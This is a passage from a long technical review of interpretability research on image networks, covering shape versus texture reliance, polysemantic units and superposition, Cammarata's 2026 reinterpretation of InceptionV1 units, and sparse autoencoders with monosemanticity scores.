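Baker and colleagues conclude that these networks have access to local shape but none to overall shape. The contrast with people is striking, but six images are a small sample, and the saw-toothed version adds new local evidence as well as removing the original edges. VGG-19 often labelled these images as poodles and other curly-haired dogs. A network that registered overall shape could give the same labels if it gave more weight to the teeth. Rearranging also had some effect, roughly halving the probability of the correct label. The results show that local edges outweigh overall shape in VGG-19's labels, but not that overall shape is absent.

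### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reject the original test on several grounds. The textures in its images contain recognisable pieces of shape, such as whole clock faces. They also fill both the object and the background, so evidence for the texture category covers more of the image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

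Their main objection is that a network can favour texture over shape when the two conflict without needing texture to recognise objects. Suppose a network recognises an object when the evidence for it reaches 5, and a typical photograph supplies 10 from texture and 8 from shape. Texture wins every conflict, so the network's shape preference is zero. But removing the texture from a typical photograph still leaves 8 from shape, which is enough for the network to recognise the object.

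Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time, without replacing it, and measured what fraction of its original accuracy each network kept. They disrupted overall shape by cutting the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the squares, and used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey. The test used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, and 20 people took part, this time choosing from written names.

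| Accuracy kept (%) | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| DeiT | 94 | 73 | 93 | 97 |
| Swin | 92 | 71 | 91 | 94 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost most of its accuracy when images were cut into small squares and shuffled, but only a fifth when the texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. When they tested ImageNet's 1,000 classes separately, the pattern held for 88 per cent of them. Zebras, spiders' webs, guacamole and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. This makes sense because a zebra's stripes or a wall's stones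 are still visible after shuffling. What a network relies on also varies with the kind of image. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images lost much more accuracy from smoothing than networks trained on everyday photographs.

However, the manipulations aren't equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape. Some of the difference between 80 and 28 per cent may reflect this imbalance. A Gaussian blur, which leaves 35 per cent of the texture, gave similar patterns in their tests across image collections, but it also removes about a third of the shape.

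Shuffling also creates seams. In a 6×6 grid, each square is about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel window avoids the seams at only about 2 per cent of positions (5/37 × 5/37). Even a BagNet, which ignores layout completely, would have a seam in almost every patch it processes. The shuffle damages the patches themselves, so a large drop in performance on this test doesn't prove that a network depends on local shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts can affect the results.

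The comparison between people and networks is more reliable, because both saw the same images. The basic ResNet-50's performance fell more than people's under every manipulation, including texture smoothing (20 per cent against 2). It therefore depends more on texture than people do, even if texture isn't what it depends on most. This is compatible with Geirhos and colleagues' result, and the two studies differ mainly in how they describe it.

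### Vision transformers and vision-language models

The last rows of the table show newer designs. The vision transformers ViT, DeiT and Swin score closer to people than the basic ResNet-50 does. But a ResNet-50 with modern training scores about the same as ViT, so much of the improvement seems to come from training. CLIP, whose image network is also a vision transformer, comes closest to people, keeping 76 per cent of its accuracy when local shape is disrupted.

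A high score in the two shape columns means that a model can recognise objects without the arrangement, which would also be true of a model that never used it. People kept 76 per cent of their accuracy on these shuffled photographs but recognised only 23 per cent of Baker's rearranged silhouettes, presumably because the photographs still had colour and texture. Modern training methods also often cover parts of the training images, which may prepare networks for damaged test images without teaching them anything about shape.

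Results from 2026 are mixed. In March, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reported that OpenCLIP models show no clear preference for shape on the usual conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The paper blames the test, because earlier work suggests that training on images and captions favours shape, but this partly assumes what the test was meant to find out. The paper's own benchmark also measures a model's sensitivity to each cue separately. Among OpenCLIP models, greater sensitivity to either cue tended to go with higher accuracy on ImageNet. Shape and texture therefore needn't compete, and a single score that trades one against the other can't show this.

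*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (July 2026) tested whether recent models distinguish an object from its background by shape. Baker and colleagues had suspected that convolutional networks have no obvious way to do this, which would explain why VGG-19 sometimes seemed to treat a drawn outline as a thin black object. The 2026 study trained probes to read the distinction from the models' activity. In several models, including ones trained on labels, on images alone and on captions, the probes worked equally well when the textures were random. The models may also use texture, and the study doesn't show that they use the distinction to name objects.

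*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested networks on conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Standard vision networks still mostly followed texture, while networks also guided by language during training shifted markedly towards shape. This agrees with CLIP's position in the table and suggests that captions change what a network learns to rely on, though how they do so is less clear.

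### Shape in single units

All these experiments except the probes judge a network by its final label. *Shape or Texture* (2021) objects that the label reveals little about the intermediate layers, which may hold information about shape that the last step gives little weight. For example, InceptionV1 has curve detectors that respond to a curve whatever its colour or texture, but its label followed texture in 68.8 per cent of the conflicts counted by Geirhos and colleagues, who call the network GoogLeNet.

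Researchers can also use stylised images to test individual units, as Bau and colleagues did in their 2020 study of VGG-16. For example, a unit that responds to photographs of airplanes is detecting shape if it still responds after style transfer has replaced the metal and paint with brushstrokes, and depends on texture if it stops. This test can clarify labels from Network Dissection, which are ambiguous because a region marked "airplane" contains both shape and texture. It can't show whether a unit that detects shape responds to the whole airplane or only to the tip of a wing.

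Some units may respond to something between a local edge and a whole shape. In V4, an area in the middle of the visual system, many cells respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp bulge at the upper right. A curve detector alone can't do this, because the response to the same curve has to depend on which side of the object it is on. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair tested AlexNet on the kind of simple shapes that drive these cells. Baker and colleagues report that some units in the middle layers responded somewhat as V4 cells do, but many others responded to few or none of the shapes. AlexNet therefore has some units whose response to outlines resembles the brain's, although its labels depend heavily on texture and local edges.

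## Why do some units respond to things that seem unrelated?

A unit that responds to a bulge in an outline will respond to many kinds of object, and a list of those objects may look random. Mu and Andreas labelled one unit "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which made sense once they noticed the vertical rails these objects share. But other units, called polysemantic, seem to respond to things that have nothing in common. Since 2020 the leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had introduced this explanation argued that it was wrong about the network that had led them to propose it.

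### Cat faces and car fronts

The best-known polysemantic unit is number 55 in mixed4e, one of InceptionV1's later layers, which researchers usually write as 4e:55. According to Olah and colleagues, it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rejected the idea that these share some subtle feature, because the images they synthesised by activation maximisation contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* likewise says the unit "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it".

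A unit can respond to several things without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to a dog's head whether it faces left or right, and in *Zoom In* Olah and colleagues don't call it polysemantic, because both are dogs' heads. The label therefore depends on whether a person sees the things as related, and people can miss a relation. The appendix to *Feature Visualization*, published three years earlier, notes that many units in mixed4e react to several concepts, though these are "usually still visually similar".

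### A car feature among dog units

The cat-and-car unit doesn't show why a network would mix features, so Olah and colleagues turned to the car detector in mixed4c, which responds to windows above wheels. The car signal went to several units in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, although that layer could have had its own car detector.

Olah and colleagues thought this mixing was "in some sense, deliberate", because the network already had a unit for cars alone and then combined its signal with other features. The mixing therefore didn't come from a failure to separate cars from dogs. They called this arrangement superposition and suggested that it saves units for more important tasks, and that later layers can still separate the features as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

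An invented example shows how a later layer could do this. Three units each respond to one kind of dog, and a car activates all three. A unit in the next layer detects cars by adding the three activations and subtracting 2. Another detects terriers by taking the first unit's activation and subtracting half the sum of the other two. The table gives the outputs of both units after ReLU.

| Image | Terrier unit | Spaniel unit | Poodle unit | Car reading | Terrier reading |
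|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spaniel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poodle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All three dogs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The three dog units store four features, but the next layer can't distinguish a photograph of all three dogs from one of a car. This causes few errors if such photographs are rare. This interpretation of the circuit also requires something in a later layer to detect the combination. If nothing does, the network isn't using the dog units to store a car.

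### Three features in two units

Superposition is easier to see in a layer with only two units, A and B. Their activations place each image at a point on a plane. If the layer stores two features, each can have its own axis. To store a third, the network can represent the three features as directions 120 degrees apart.

| Feature | Angle | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 30° | 0.87 | 0.5 |
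| Car | 150° | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Tree | 270° | 0 | −1 |

Unit B outputs 0.5 for both a cat and a car, so a researcher who looked only at unit B would call it polysemantic. The next layer can still read out each feature by multiplying the two units' activations by that feature's two numbers and adding the results. For a photograph of a cat, the cat reading is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The car reading is 0.87 × (−0.87) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.5, and the tree reading is also −0.5. ReLU sets both negative readings to zero, so only the cat reading remains.

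If the photograph shows a cat and a car, their activations add up to 0 for unit A and 1 for unit B. The cat and car readings are each 0.5, half what they should be. If a tree appears as well, both units' activations are 0, and the network can't distinguish the photograph from a blank one.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each feature appears in one photograph in 100, independently of the others, a photograph of a cat also contains a car or a tree only about 2 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99²). If each appears in half of all photographs, a photograph of a cat also contains one or both 75 per cent of the time.

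In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to see how they would arrange features. The simplest network compresses the strengths of five features into two numbers and is trained to restore all five, with more weight on some features than on others. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two with the most weight at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Small networks therefore learn superposition, but only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

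*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an account for lay readers, describes a similar scheme in which two units represent five concepts. For example, activations of 0.5 and 0 mean a dog, while 1 and 0.5 mean an apple. The five directions form a pentagon, with neighbouring directions only 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active, reading it out as before gives 1, but each of its two neighbours also reads 0.31, so the network has to subtract a constant to remove these false readings. Representing more features with the same number of units increases this interference.

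Large layers have room for far more features. Mixed4e has 832 units, and two random directions in a space of that size typically overlap by about 1/√832, or 0.035. If ten other features are active, the errors from their overlaps partly cancel and add up to about √10 × 0.035 = 0.11, compared with a signal of 1. If 200 are active, the error is about 0.49. A layer of this size could therefore hold thousands of features, provided only a few are active at once.

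ReLU causes a problem for this arithmetic, however. In the two-unit example, a tree gives activations of 0 and −1, which ReLU turns into 0 and 0, the same as a blank photograph. Adding 1 to both activations would avoid this, but the units would then be active even for a blank photograph, whereas real units seem to be inactive most of the time. *Zoom In* reports that its hand-labelled curve detector, for instance, fired in only 11 per cent of cases.

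Elhage and colleagues also found polysemantic units in a toy network that applied ReLU to the compressed layer, so ReLU doesn't rule out superposition. But superposition may be less common among units than elsewhere in a network. Linsefors (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026) expects something like it in the numbers that pass between a transformer's blocks but not in the feed-forward units, partly because the interference would be too noisy.

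### Mixed units without a shortage of units

A unit can respond to two unrelated things even when the layer has enough units to give each feature its own. Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and only two features, dogs and cars. A dog gives activations of 0.9 in A and 0.4 in B, and a car gives 0.4 in A and 0.9 in B. Both units respond to both features because each feature is represented by a combination of units rather than by a single unit. The next layer can still separate the features perfectly, with no interference. For example, it can detect dogs by computing 0.9A − 0.4B, which is 0.65 for a dog and 0 for a car. When both appear, each unit's activation is 1.3 and the result is still 0.65.

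Bau and colleagues' rotation test limits this explanation. A random rotation cut the number of unique detectors by 80 per cent, which wouldn't have happened if features had no tendency to line up with units. But features could still be partly out of line with units, or line up well with some units and not others.

Mixed units can also be accidents of training. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, argue that random initial weights may tie two features to the same unit, and that training can then strengthen both ties even if other units are free. Suppose 100 features each settle on one of 400 units at random. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 400 chance of landing on the same unit, so on average about 12 pairs will share one. If the cat-and-car unit arose this way, training InceptionV1 again from different random weights should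 usually produce other pairings.

A unit may also have a single meaning that people fail to recognise. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's value rises when a system gets warmer, but sometimes also when two gases mix, so the researcher wrongly concludes that it is polysemantic.

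### A V shape and a pose

The two classic examples from *Zoom In* may be cases of an overlooked property. Cammarata argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the *Zoom In* team misread both. He was on that team and found the car-among-dogs circuit with Olah in 2019.

According to Cammarata, the cat-and-car unit detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 about the essay, lists some of the things that excite the unit: the pointed face of a fox, jets of flame, the tapering front of a car and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels give the unit its most negative values.

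Cammarata thinks the team missed this because of how activation maximisation works. The algorithm makes any change to the image that raises the activation, and ImageNet contains many cats and dogs. The synthesised image can therefore acquire whiskers and fur even if the unit mainly responds to something else. For the new analysis, he adjusted the regularisation so that synthesised images activate the unit by the same path through the network as photographs do. He also compared the images that activate the unit most with those that give the lowest values.

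Cammarata reinterprets the "dog" units in a similar way. He argues that they respond when an object directly faces the camera and its two sides match, and that the synthesised images showed dogs because dogs dominate the training photographs. He used software agents to trace the signal and switch off connections, and found that the car signal passes through these units to the circuits that classify cars and those that classify dogs. On this account, the units add the information that the car is facing forwards. He writes that nothing in the later layers uses the combination that was supposed to store the car, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

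That is a serious objection to the original interpretation, because the car feature is stored only if the network can retrieve it. It also suggests a simple test. If the units store a car feature, they should respond to a car seen from any angle, but if they detect pose, they should respond to a car seen from the front and not when it is seen from the side.

The evidence for the V shape is harder to judge. Geirhos and colleagues showed that InceptionV1 processes synthetic images differently from photographs in most of its layers, which supports Cammarata's distrust of the old visualisations. But the eyes and whiskers in those visualisations still helped to activate the unit, so it could respond to both V shapes and whiskers. Cat legs, also in the original description, fit a V shape less obviously.

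The negative values show that the unit's weights count against round shapes, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. As Hamblin and colleagues pointed out, ReLU sets negative values to zero before they reach later layers, so the contrast between V shapes and round shapes may not affect the rest of the network.

Drawings would provide better evidence. If 4e:55 detects V shapes, a drawn V of any colour or texture should excite it strongly, and rounding the point should weaken the response. *Zoom In* tested its curve detectors with similar drawings.

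### Retraining InceptionV1

Superposition is thought to result from a shortage of units, so a network shouldn't become much more readable unless it gets more units or has fewer features to store. Cammarata reports that InceptionV1 became much more readable with the same size and training data. When researchers first studied its last layer, they found almost no units they could easily interpret. After he retrained the network with newer design changes that help deep layers learn, 99 to 100 per cent of the units in that layer were easy to interpret.

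Cammarata's explanation is that the old design prevented the deep layers from learning properly, and that weak visualisation methods made them look even worse. He also trained versions of the improved network that differed in size by a factor of 300, and found them broadly readable at every size. If superposition were occurring, the smallest networks should have contained the most arbitrary mixtures. He reports that their units covered broader concepts instead. For example, a small network had one unit for many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate units for specific cars.

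If other researchers confirm the comparison between the old and new designs, it will be strong evidence that a shortage of units didn't cause most of the mixed responses in InceptionV1's last layer. But whether a unit is "easy to interpret" is a judgement, and the result depends on how strict that judgement is. Cammarata himself warns that a similar figure for language models varies with how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing. A unit whose strongest images all show cars could count as easy to interpret even if half of its weaker responses are to something else.

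The result also conflicts with Dravid and colleagues' finding that in larger OpenCLIP models, fewer of the units not shared across networks seem to have a single meaning. The two studies examined different network designs and used different judges. Cammarata's highest figure is also for one layer of an image classifier, while OpenCLIP learns from captions. It isn't yet clear which of these differences explains the disagreement.

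### Squeezing a layer to ten units

Cammarata also tested what happens when a layer has very few units. According to 雷峰网, he reduced mixed3b, the layer that contains the curve detectors, from 480 units to ten and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no connections that bypass this layer, so all the information had to pass through the ten units.

All ten units were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings and replaced ten separate curve detectors, each for a different orientation. Two others covered the many varieties of circle. The network seems to have merged related features, with no sign that it combined unrelated ones.

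However, the superposition hypothesis doesn't clearly predict a jumble in this case. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, superposition appeared only when few features were active at once. Suppose the original layer had 480 features, one for each unit, and each was active in 11 per cent of cases, like the hand-labelled curve detector. About 53 would then be active at once. In a space of ten dimensions, the interference between them would be more than twice as strong as the signal (√(53/10) ≈ 2.3). A network would perform better if it kept a few broad features and dropped the rest, much as the toy network did when all its features were present.

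A better test would apply a milder squeeze to a late layer, where features such as fish or shopping carts are rare and seldom appear together. The toy models predict that superposition is most useful there. If units in such a layer also merged only related things, that would be much stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata accepts that many units respond to several things, but argues that the things are rarely arbitrary. He attributes this to a process he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a unit that responds to one thing comes to respond to related things, and then to things related to those. In one of his examples, a language model's unit for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent.

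雷峰网 describes a vision unit that responds to rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things because of their colour and to balls because they are round. Its responses also extend from flower fields to dogs standing in them, and finally to broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would think the unit mixed two unrelated things.

Earlier results fit this idea. When Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet network on scenes, units whose labels changed often came to respond to something similar in shape, texture or colour. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, tracked the least interpretable units he could find, and saw their responses extend to what he considers reasonably related features.

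But a chain of this kind can connect almost anything. Pointed faces could link cats and cars, as could shiny eyes and headlights, or cats' liking for sitting on warm bonnets. If any link is acceptable after the fact, no mixture could count as evidence against recursive generalisation. To test the idea, researchers could save copies of a network throughout training and have people predict from one copy what a unit will respond to in the next. They could then check whether those predictions are more accurate than guesses about randomly paired units.

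Intermediate images would also help show how a unit came to respond to two seemingly unrelated subjects. If the range of images it responds to grew in small steps, it should also respond to images that fall between the two subjects, unless it later stopped doing so. A unit that came to mix two features by chance, or because the layer had too few units, need not respond to anything in between.

Even if the account is correct, mixed units remain a practical problem. Someone who sees that a unit responds to rapeseed can't infer that it will also respond to broccoli. Knowing that the connection has a history helps explain the unit but doesn't make it a reliable detector of either plant.

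### Replies to the essay

The essay drew enthusiastic praise and some sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, includes three critical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, one that leaves the hard problems as hard as they were. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, puts the share of the leading models' inner workings that anyone understands at below 0.01 per cent, and objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture of interpretability much.

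These objections are mostly about how much the essay matters for understanding today's largest models. Hilton could be right about those models even if 4e:55 detects a V shape, since knowing what a unit responds to explains only a small part of how a network reaches its answers. Potts's charge applies more directly to the vision results, and Cammarata partly accepts it by calling the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. He also told *MIT Technology Review* that the news isn't a full solution and that it's still unclear how much combinations of units matter.

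As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have repeated the analysis of 4e:55, the retraining of InceptionV1 or the squeeze test. Later research has concentrated on language models. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that units in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested the sparsity claim in 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their units to process each word or word fragment, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many units as the smallest.

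Research on language models suggests a way to study vision units, which is to look at what each unit contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this for language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One unit fired for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the unit made the word "John" more likely, and the answers were John the Ripper and John. Shone and Dunlap found that units contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

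Examining only the inputs would not have revealed what the two questions had in common. Researchers could study 4e:55 similarly, by checking whether it affects later layers in the same way when it responds to a cat as when it responds to a car.

### Splitting a mixed unit by its inputs

Tracing a unit's inputs is another way to test whether it has one meaning or several. A unit might respond to both cat faces and car fronts because it detects V shapes. In that case, both might reach it through some of the same units in the previous layer. If the unit instead combines two unrelated features, they may arrive by separate routes.

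*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to split polysemantic units. For the images that excite a unit most, the researchers calculated how much each unit in the layer before contributed to its activation. They then grouped the images by these contributions and treated each group, with the inputs that mattered for it, as a "virtual" unit. In ResNets trained on ImageNet, images within these groups were more alike, as measured with CLIP, than images within groups based on activations alone.

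Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, rewrote a network's weights to split one channel into several. Their method relies on the different concepts in a channel producing different patterns of activity in the previous layer. One of their examples is a ResNet-50 channel that fires for both digital clocks and cauliflower.

In a simplified example of such a split, a channel gives a weight of 2 to an earlier unit that detects glowing digits and a weight of 2 to another that detects bumpy white surfaces. A clock activates the digit unit at 3, and a cauliflower activates the surface unit at 3, so the channel outputs 6 for either. A researcher can replace this channel with two that each keep one of the incoming weights and all of the original's outgoing weights. One then outputs 6 for clocks and 0 for cauliflower, the other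 does the reverse, and the next layer receives the same total as before. This split wouldn't be possible if the original channel detected a property that clocks and cauliflower share and received it through a single earlier unit.

The clock-and-cauliflower channel therefore seems to respond to a real mixture of features, rather than to a shared property that observers have overlooked. This doesn't explain why the mixture formed. Superposition, features that don't align with single units, or an accident of training could each produce separate routes into one channel. Recursive generalisation could too, if the unit acquired new inputs as its range grew. To favour superposition in particular, researchers would also have to show that the layer had too few units for its features, or that a later layer reads the clock feature from a combination of channels.

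The results from *PURE* are more ambiguous. CLIP's measure of similarity depends largely on what images show, so foxes and flames would score as different even if a unit responded to the same V shape in both. Separate inputs don't prove that two things are unrelated either. InceptionV1's unit for dogs' heads gets its input for left-facing and right-facing heads from two different sets of units, so this method could split it in two, although few people would call it polysemantic. The method is most convincing in cases like clocks and cauliflower, where the inputs differ and no one can name a shared property.

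*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that sparse autoencoders can break some of the network's polysemantic units into cleaner features. This doesn't show whether the units were mixtures of unrelated features or the method split broad but coherent features into narrower ones.

Examining the inputs to 4e:55 could help us choose between these explanations. If foxes, flames and car fronts all excite it through earlier units that respond to converging edges, Cammarata's explanation will look much stronger. If cats excite it through units for fur and eyes, and cars through units for headlights and shiny metal, the description in *Zoom In* is closer to the truth.

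## Are directions across many units easier to interpret than single units?

Hesse and colleagues could split the clock-and-cauliflower channel because both concepts sat in one unit. If a network spreads a feature over many units, researchers need a direction that combines several of them. Any layer with more than one unit has infinitely many directions, and the rotation test showed that random directions match named concepts less well than single units do. So whether directions are easier to interpret than single units depends on how researchers choose them. They can start from a concept and look for its direction, or let an algorithm find directions and then work out what each one responds to.

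### Starting from labelled examples

Fong and Vedaldi took the first approach in *Net2Vec* (2018). They kept Network Dissection's labelled images and thresholds but used several units together to outline a concept. At each position, a unit counts as 1 if it is above its threshold and 0 if it isn't. The method then computes

M = σ(w₁ × unit 1 + w₂ × unit 2 + …),

where σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights until M is close to 1 on the pixels people marked as the concept and close to 0 elsewhere. The weights are the concept's direction.

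Suppose a bus covers 1,000 pixels. One unit is active on 400 pixels around the front, 300 of them on the bus, so its IoU is 300/1,100, or 0.27. Another is active on 500 pixels along the windows, 400 of them on the bus, so its IoU is 400/1,100, or 0.36. If their active areas don't overlap, the two units together cover 700 pixels of the bus and 200 outside it, and the IoU rises to 700/1,200, or 0.58. Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts needed several units, and that one unit often helped to encode several concepts.

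Concept activation vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in the same year, don't require anyone to mark pixels. The researcher collects photographs that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random photographs. A classifier learns a flat boundary between the activations of the two sets, and the direction at right angles to that boundary is the vector for stripes. For each photograph of a zebra, Kim and colleagues then calculated whether a small step in this direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". If it would for 80 of 100 photographs, the score for stripes is 0.8. Even a meaningless direction gets some score, so they made other vectors from sets of random photographs and checked that the scores for stripes were reliably different from the scores for those vectors.

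Both methods find only concepts that someone has labelled. They also pick up whatever else distinguishes the labelled examples. If most of the striped examples were photographed outdoors, the vector for stripes will partly track outdoor features such as grass. A classifier that can weight hundreds of units may also combine them in a way that no later layer does, so a direction that fits a concept well isn't necessarily one the network uses.

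### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, give the basic form. The input x is the list of a layer's activations at one position in an image. The encoder turns it into a longer list z, with one number for each entry in the dictionary, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

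z = ReLU((x − b) × W_enc + c)

x̂ = z × W_dec + b

The tables of weights, W_enc and W_dec, and the constants b and c all come from training. Each row of W_dec is one entry's direction. Training minimises

loss = (squared difference between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the numbers in z).

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate. The second makes z sparse, meaning that most of its numbers are zero, and λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy.

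The two-unit layer from the previous section shows why sparsity helps. There, a cat gives activations of 0.87 and 0.5. A dictionary with one entry per unit reconstructs the cat perfectly with outputs of 0.87 and 0.5, which add up to 1.37. A dictionary with one entry for each of the layer's three features, cat, car and tree, also reconstructs it perfectly. After ReLU, its encoder outputs 1 for cat and 0 for the other two, and the decoder multiplies the cat direction by 1, so the outputs add up to only 1. The sparsity term therefore favours the dictionary that separates the three features, even though the SAE is trained without labels.

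The penalty also trains the SAE to produce outputs that are too small. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the correct cat output is 1. An output of 1 gives a total loss of 0.1, all of it from the penalty. An output of 0.95 adds a reconstruction error of 0.05², or 0.0025, but lowers the penalty to 0.095, so the total falls to 0.0975. Many recent versions, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty, keep the k largest outputs and set the rest to zero.

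### New curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with two to eight times as many entries as inputs on five early layers of the network. To avoid relying only on the images that activated an entry most, she divided the range from zero to its maximum activation into ten equal intervals and looked at photographs from each.

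One SAE entry responded to a gradual change in brightness. The unit that contributed most to it was one Olah and colleagues hadn't been able to categorise. Another unit responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The SAE seemed to split this unit into one entry for boundaries in general and another for fur boundaries.

Gorton tested the SAE's curve entries with drawn curves like those used on the original units. Some entries closely matched known units, while others responded to orientations between the ones those units detect. An SAE can only combine the activations it receives, so the layer must already have carried some information about these orientations, even though no single unit stood out as their detector.

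The most detailed example is a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE represented it mainly with three entries, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty. The maximum activation of the double-curve entry fell, and the maximum activations of the two single-curve entries rose. This supports her interpretation, but it also shows that the entries depend partly on the strength of the penalty, which the researcher chooses. Gorton thinks her examples are representative, but she presents them as an early report and didn't systematically test whether they are.

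### Vision transformers and single-concept scores

Results from transformers are less clear-cut. Liao and colleagues trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, using one dictionary for both image patches and pieces of text. An entry that seemed to stand for a park bench was also active on the surrounding grass. Another that seemed to stand for rice also responded to a shelf background of a similar colour.

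They measured this with a monosemanticity score, which is high when the inputs that activate an entry resemble one another. A separate network turns each input into a list of numbers. The score is the average similarity between these lists, with more weight given to inputs that activate the entry strongly. In layer 15, the SAE scored 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. Liao and colleagues suggest that SAEs do worse on images because they process each patch separately, while an object usually covers many neighbouring patches.

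They therefore grouped patches that are close together and linked by the model's attention, and added two penalties to training. One discourages an entry from being active in several groups, and the other encourages the patches within a group to share a few entries. In layer 15, the average overlap between entries and groups rose from 0.516 to 0.594, and the reconstruction still captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in activity. But the test used groups made by the same procedure as those in the penalties, so some of the improvement follows directly from the training. A match between the entries and outlines drawn by people would be more convincing.

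The gap between images and text may also depend on how the score works. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, computed the score with different encoders. The average similarity between two images was 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels or captions. CLIP therefore gave higher scores, whether or not the entries were more coherent. Average similarity may also differ between pairs of texts and pairs of images, in which case 0.869 and 0.492 aren't on the same scale. The examples of benches and rice show that visual entries can be mixed, but the two scores aren't enough to tell how much worse these entries are than text entries.

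Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no outside encoder. They take pairs of images that activate a dictionary entry and compare which other entries each image activates. If one image activates entries 2, 5, 8 and 9 and the other activates 2, 5, 9 and 11, they share three of the five entries, for a score of 0.6. One DINOv3 entry responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. It ranked below an entry for islands and musical instruments on the new score but above it on the older one. However, the new score relies on the dictionary it is supposed to judge, so two unrelated images will count as similar if they activate the same vague entries.

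### Are units in larger networks easier to interpret?

These scores are substitutes for human judgement, so several groups have tested people directly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, began with single units. One might expect larger networks to have clearer units because having more units reduces the need to store several features in each, and because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps by using features that people also use.

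They used Borowski and colleagues' choice task on 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labelled photographs and others on 400 million captioned images.

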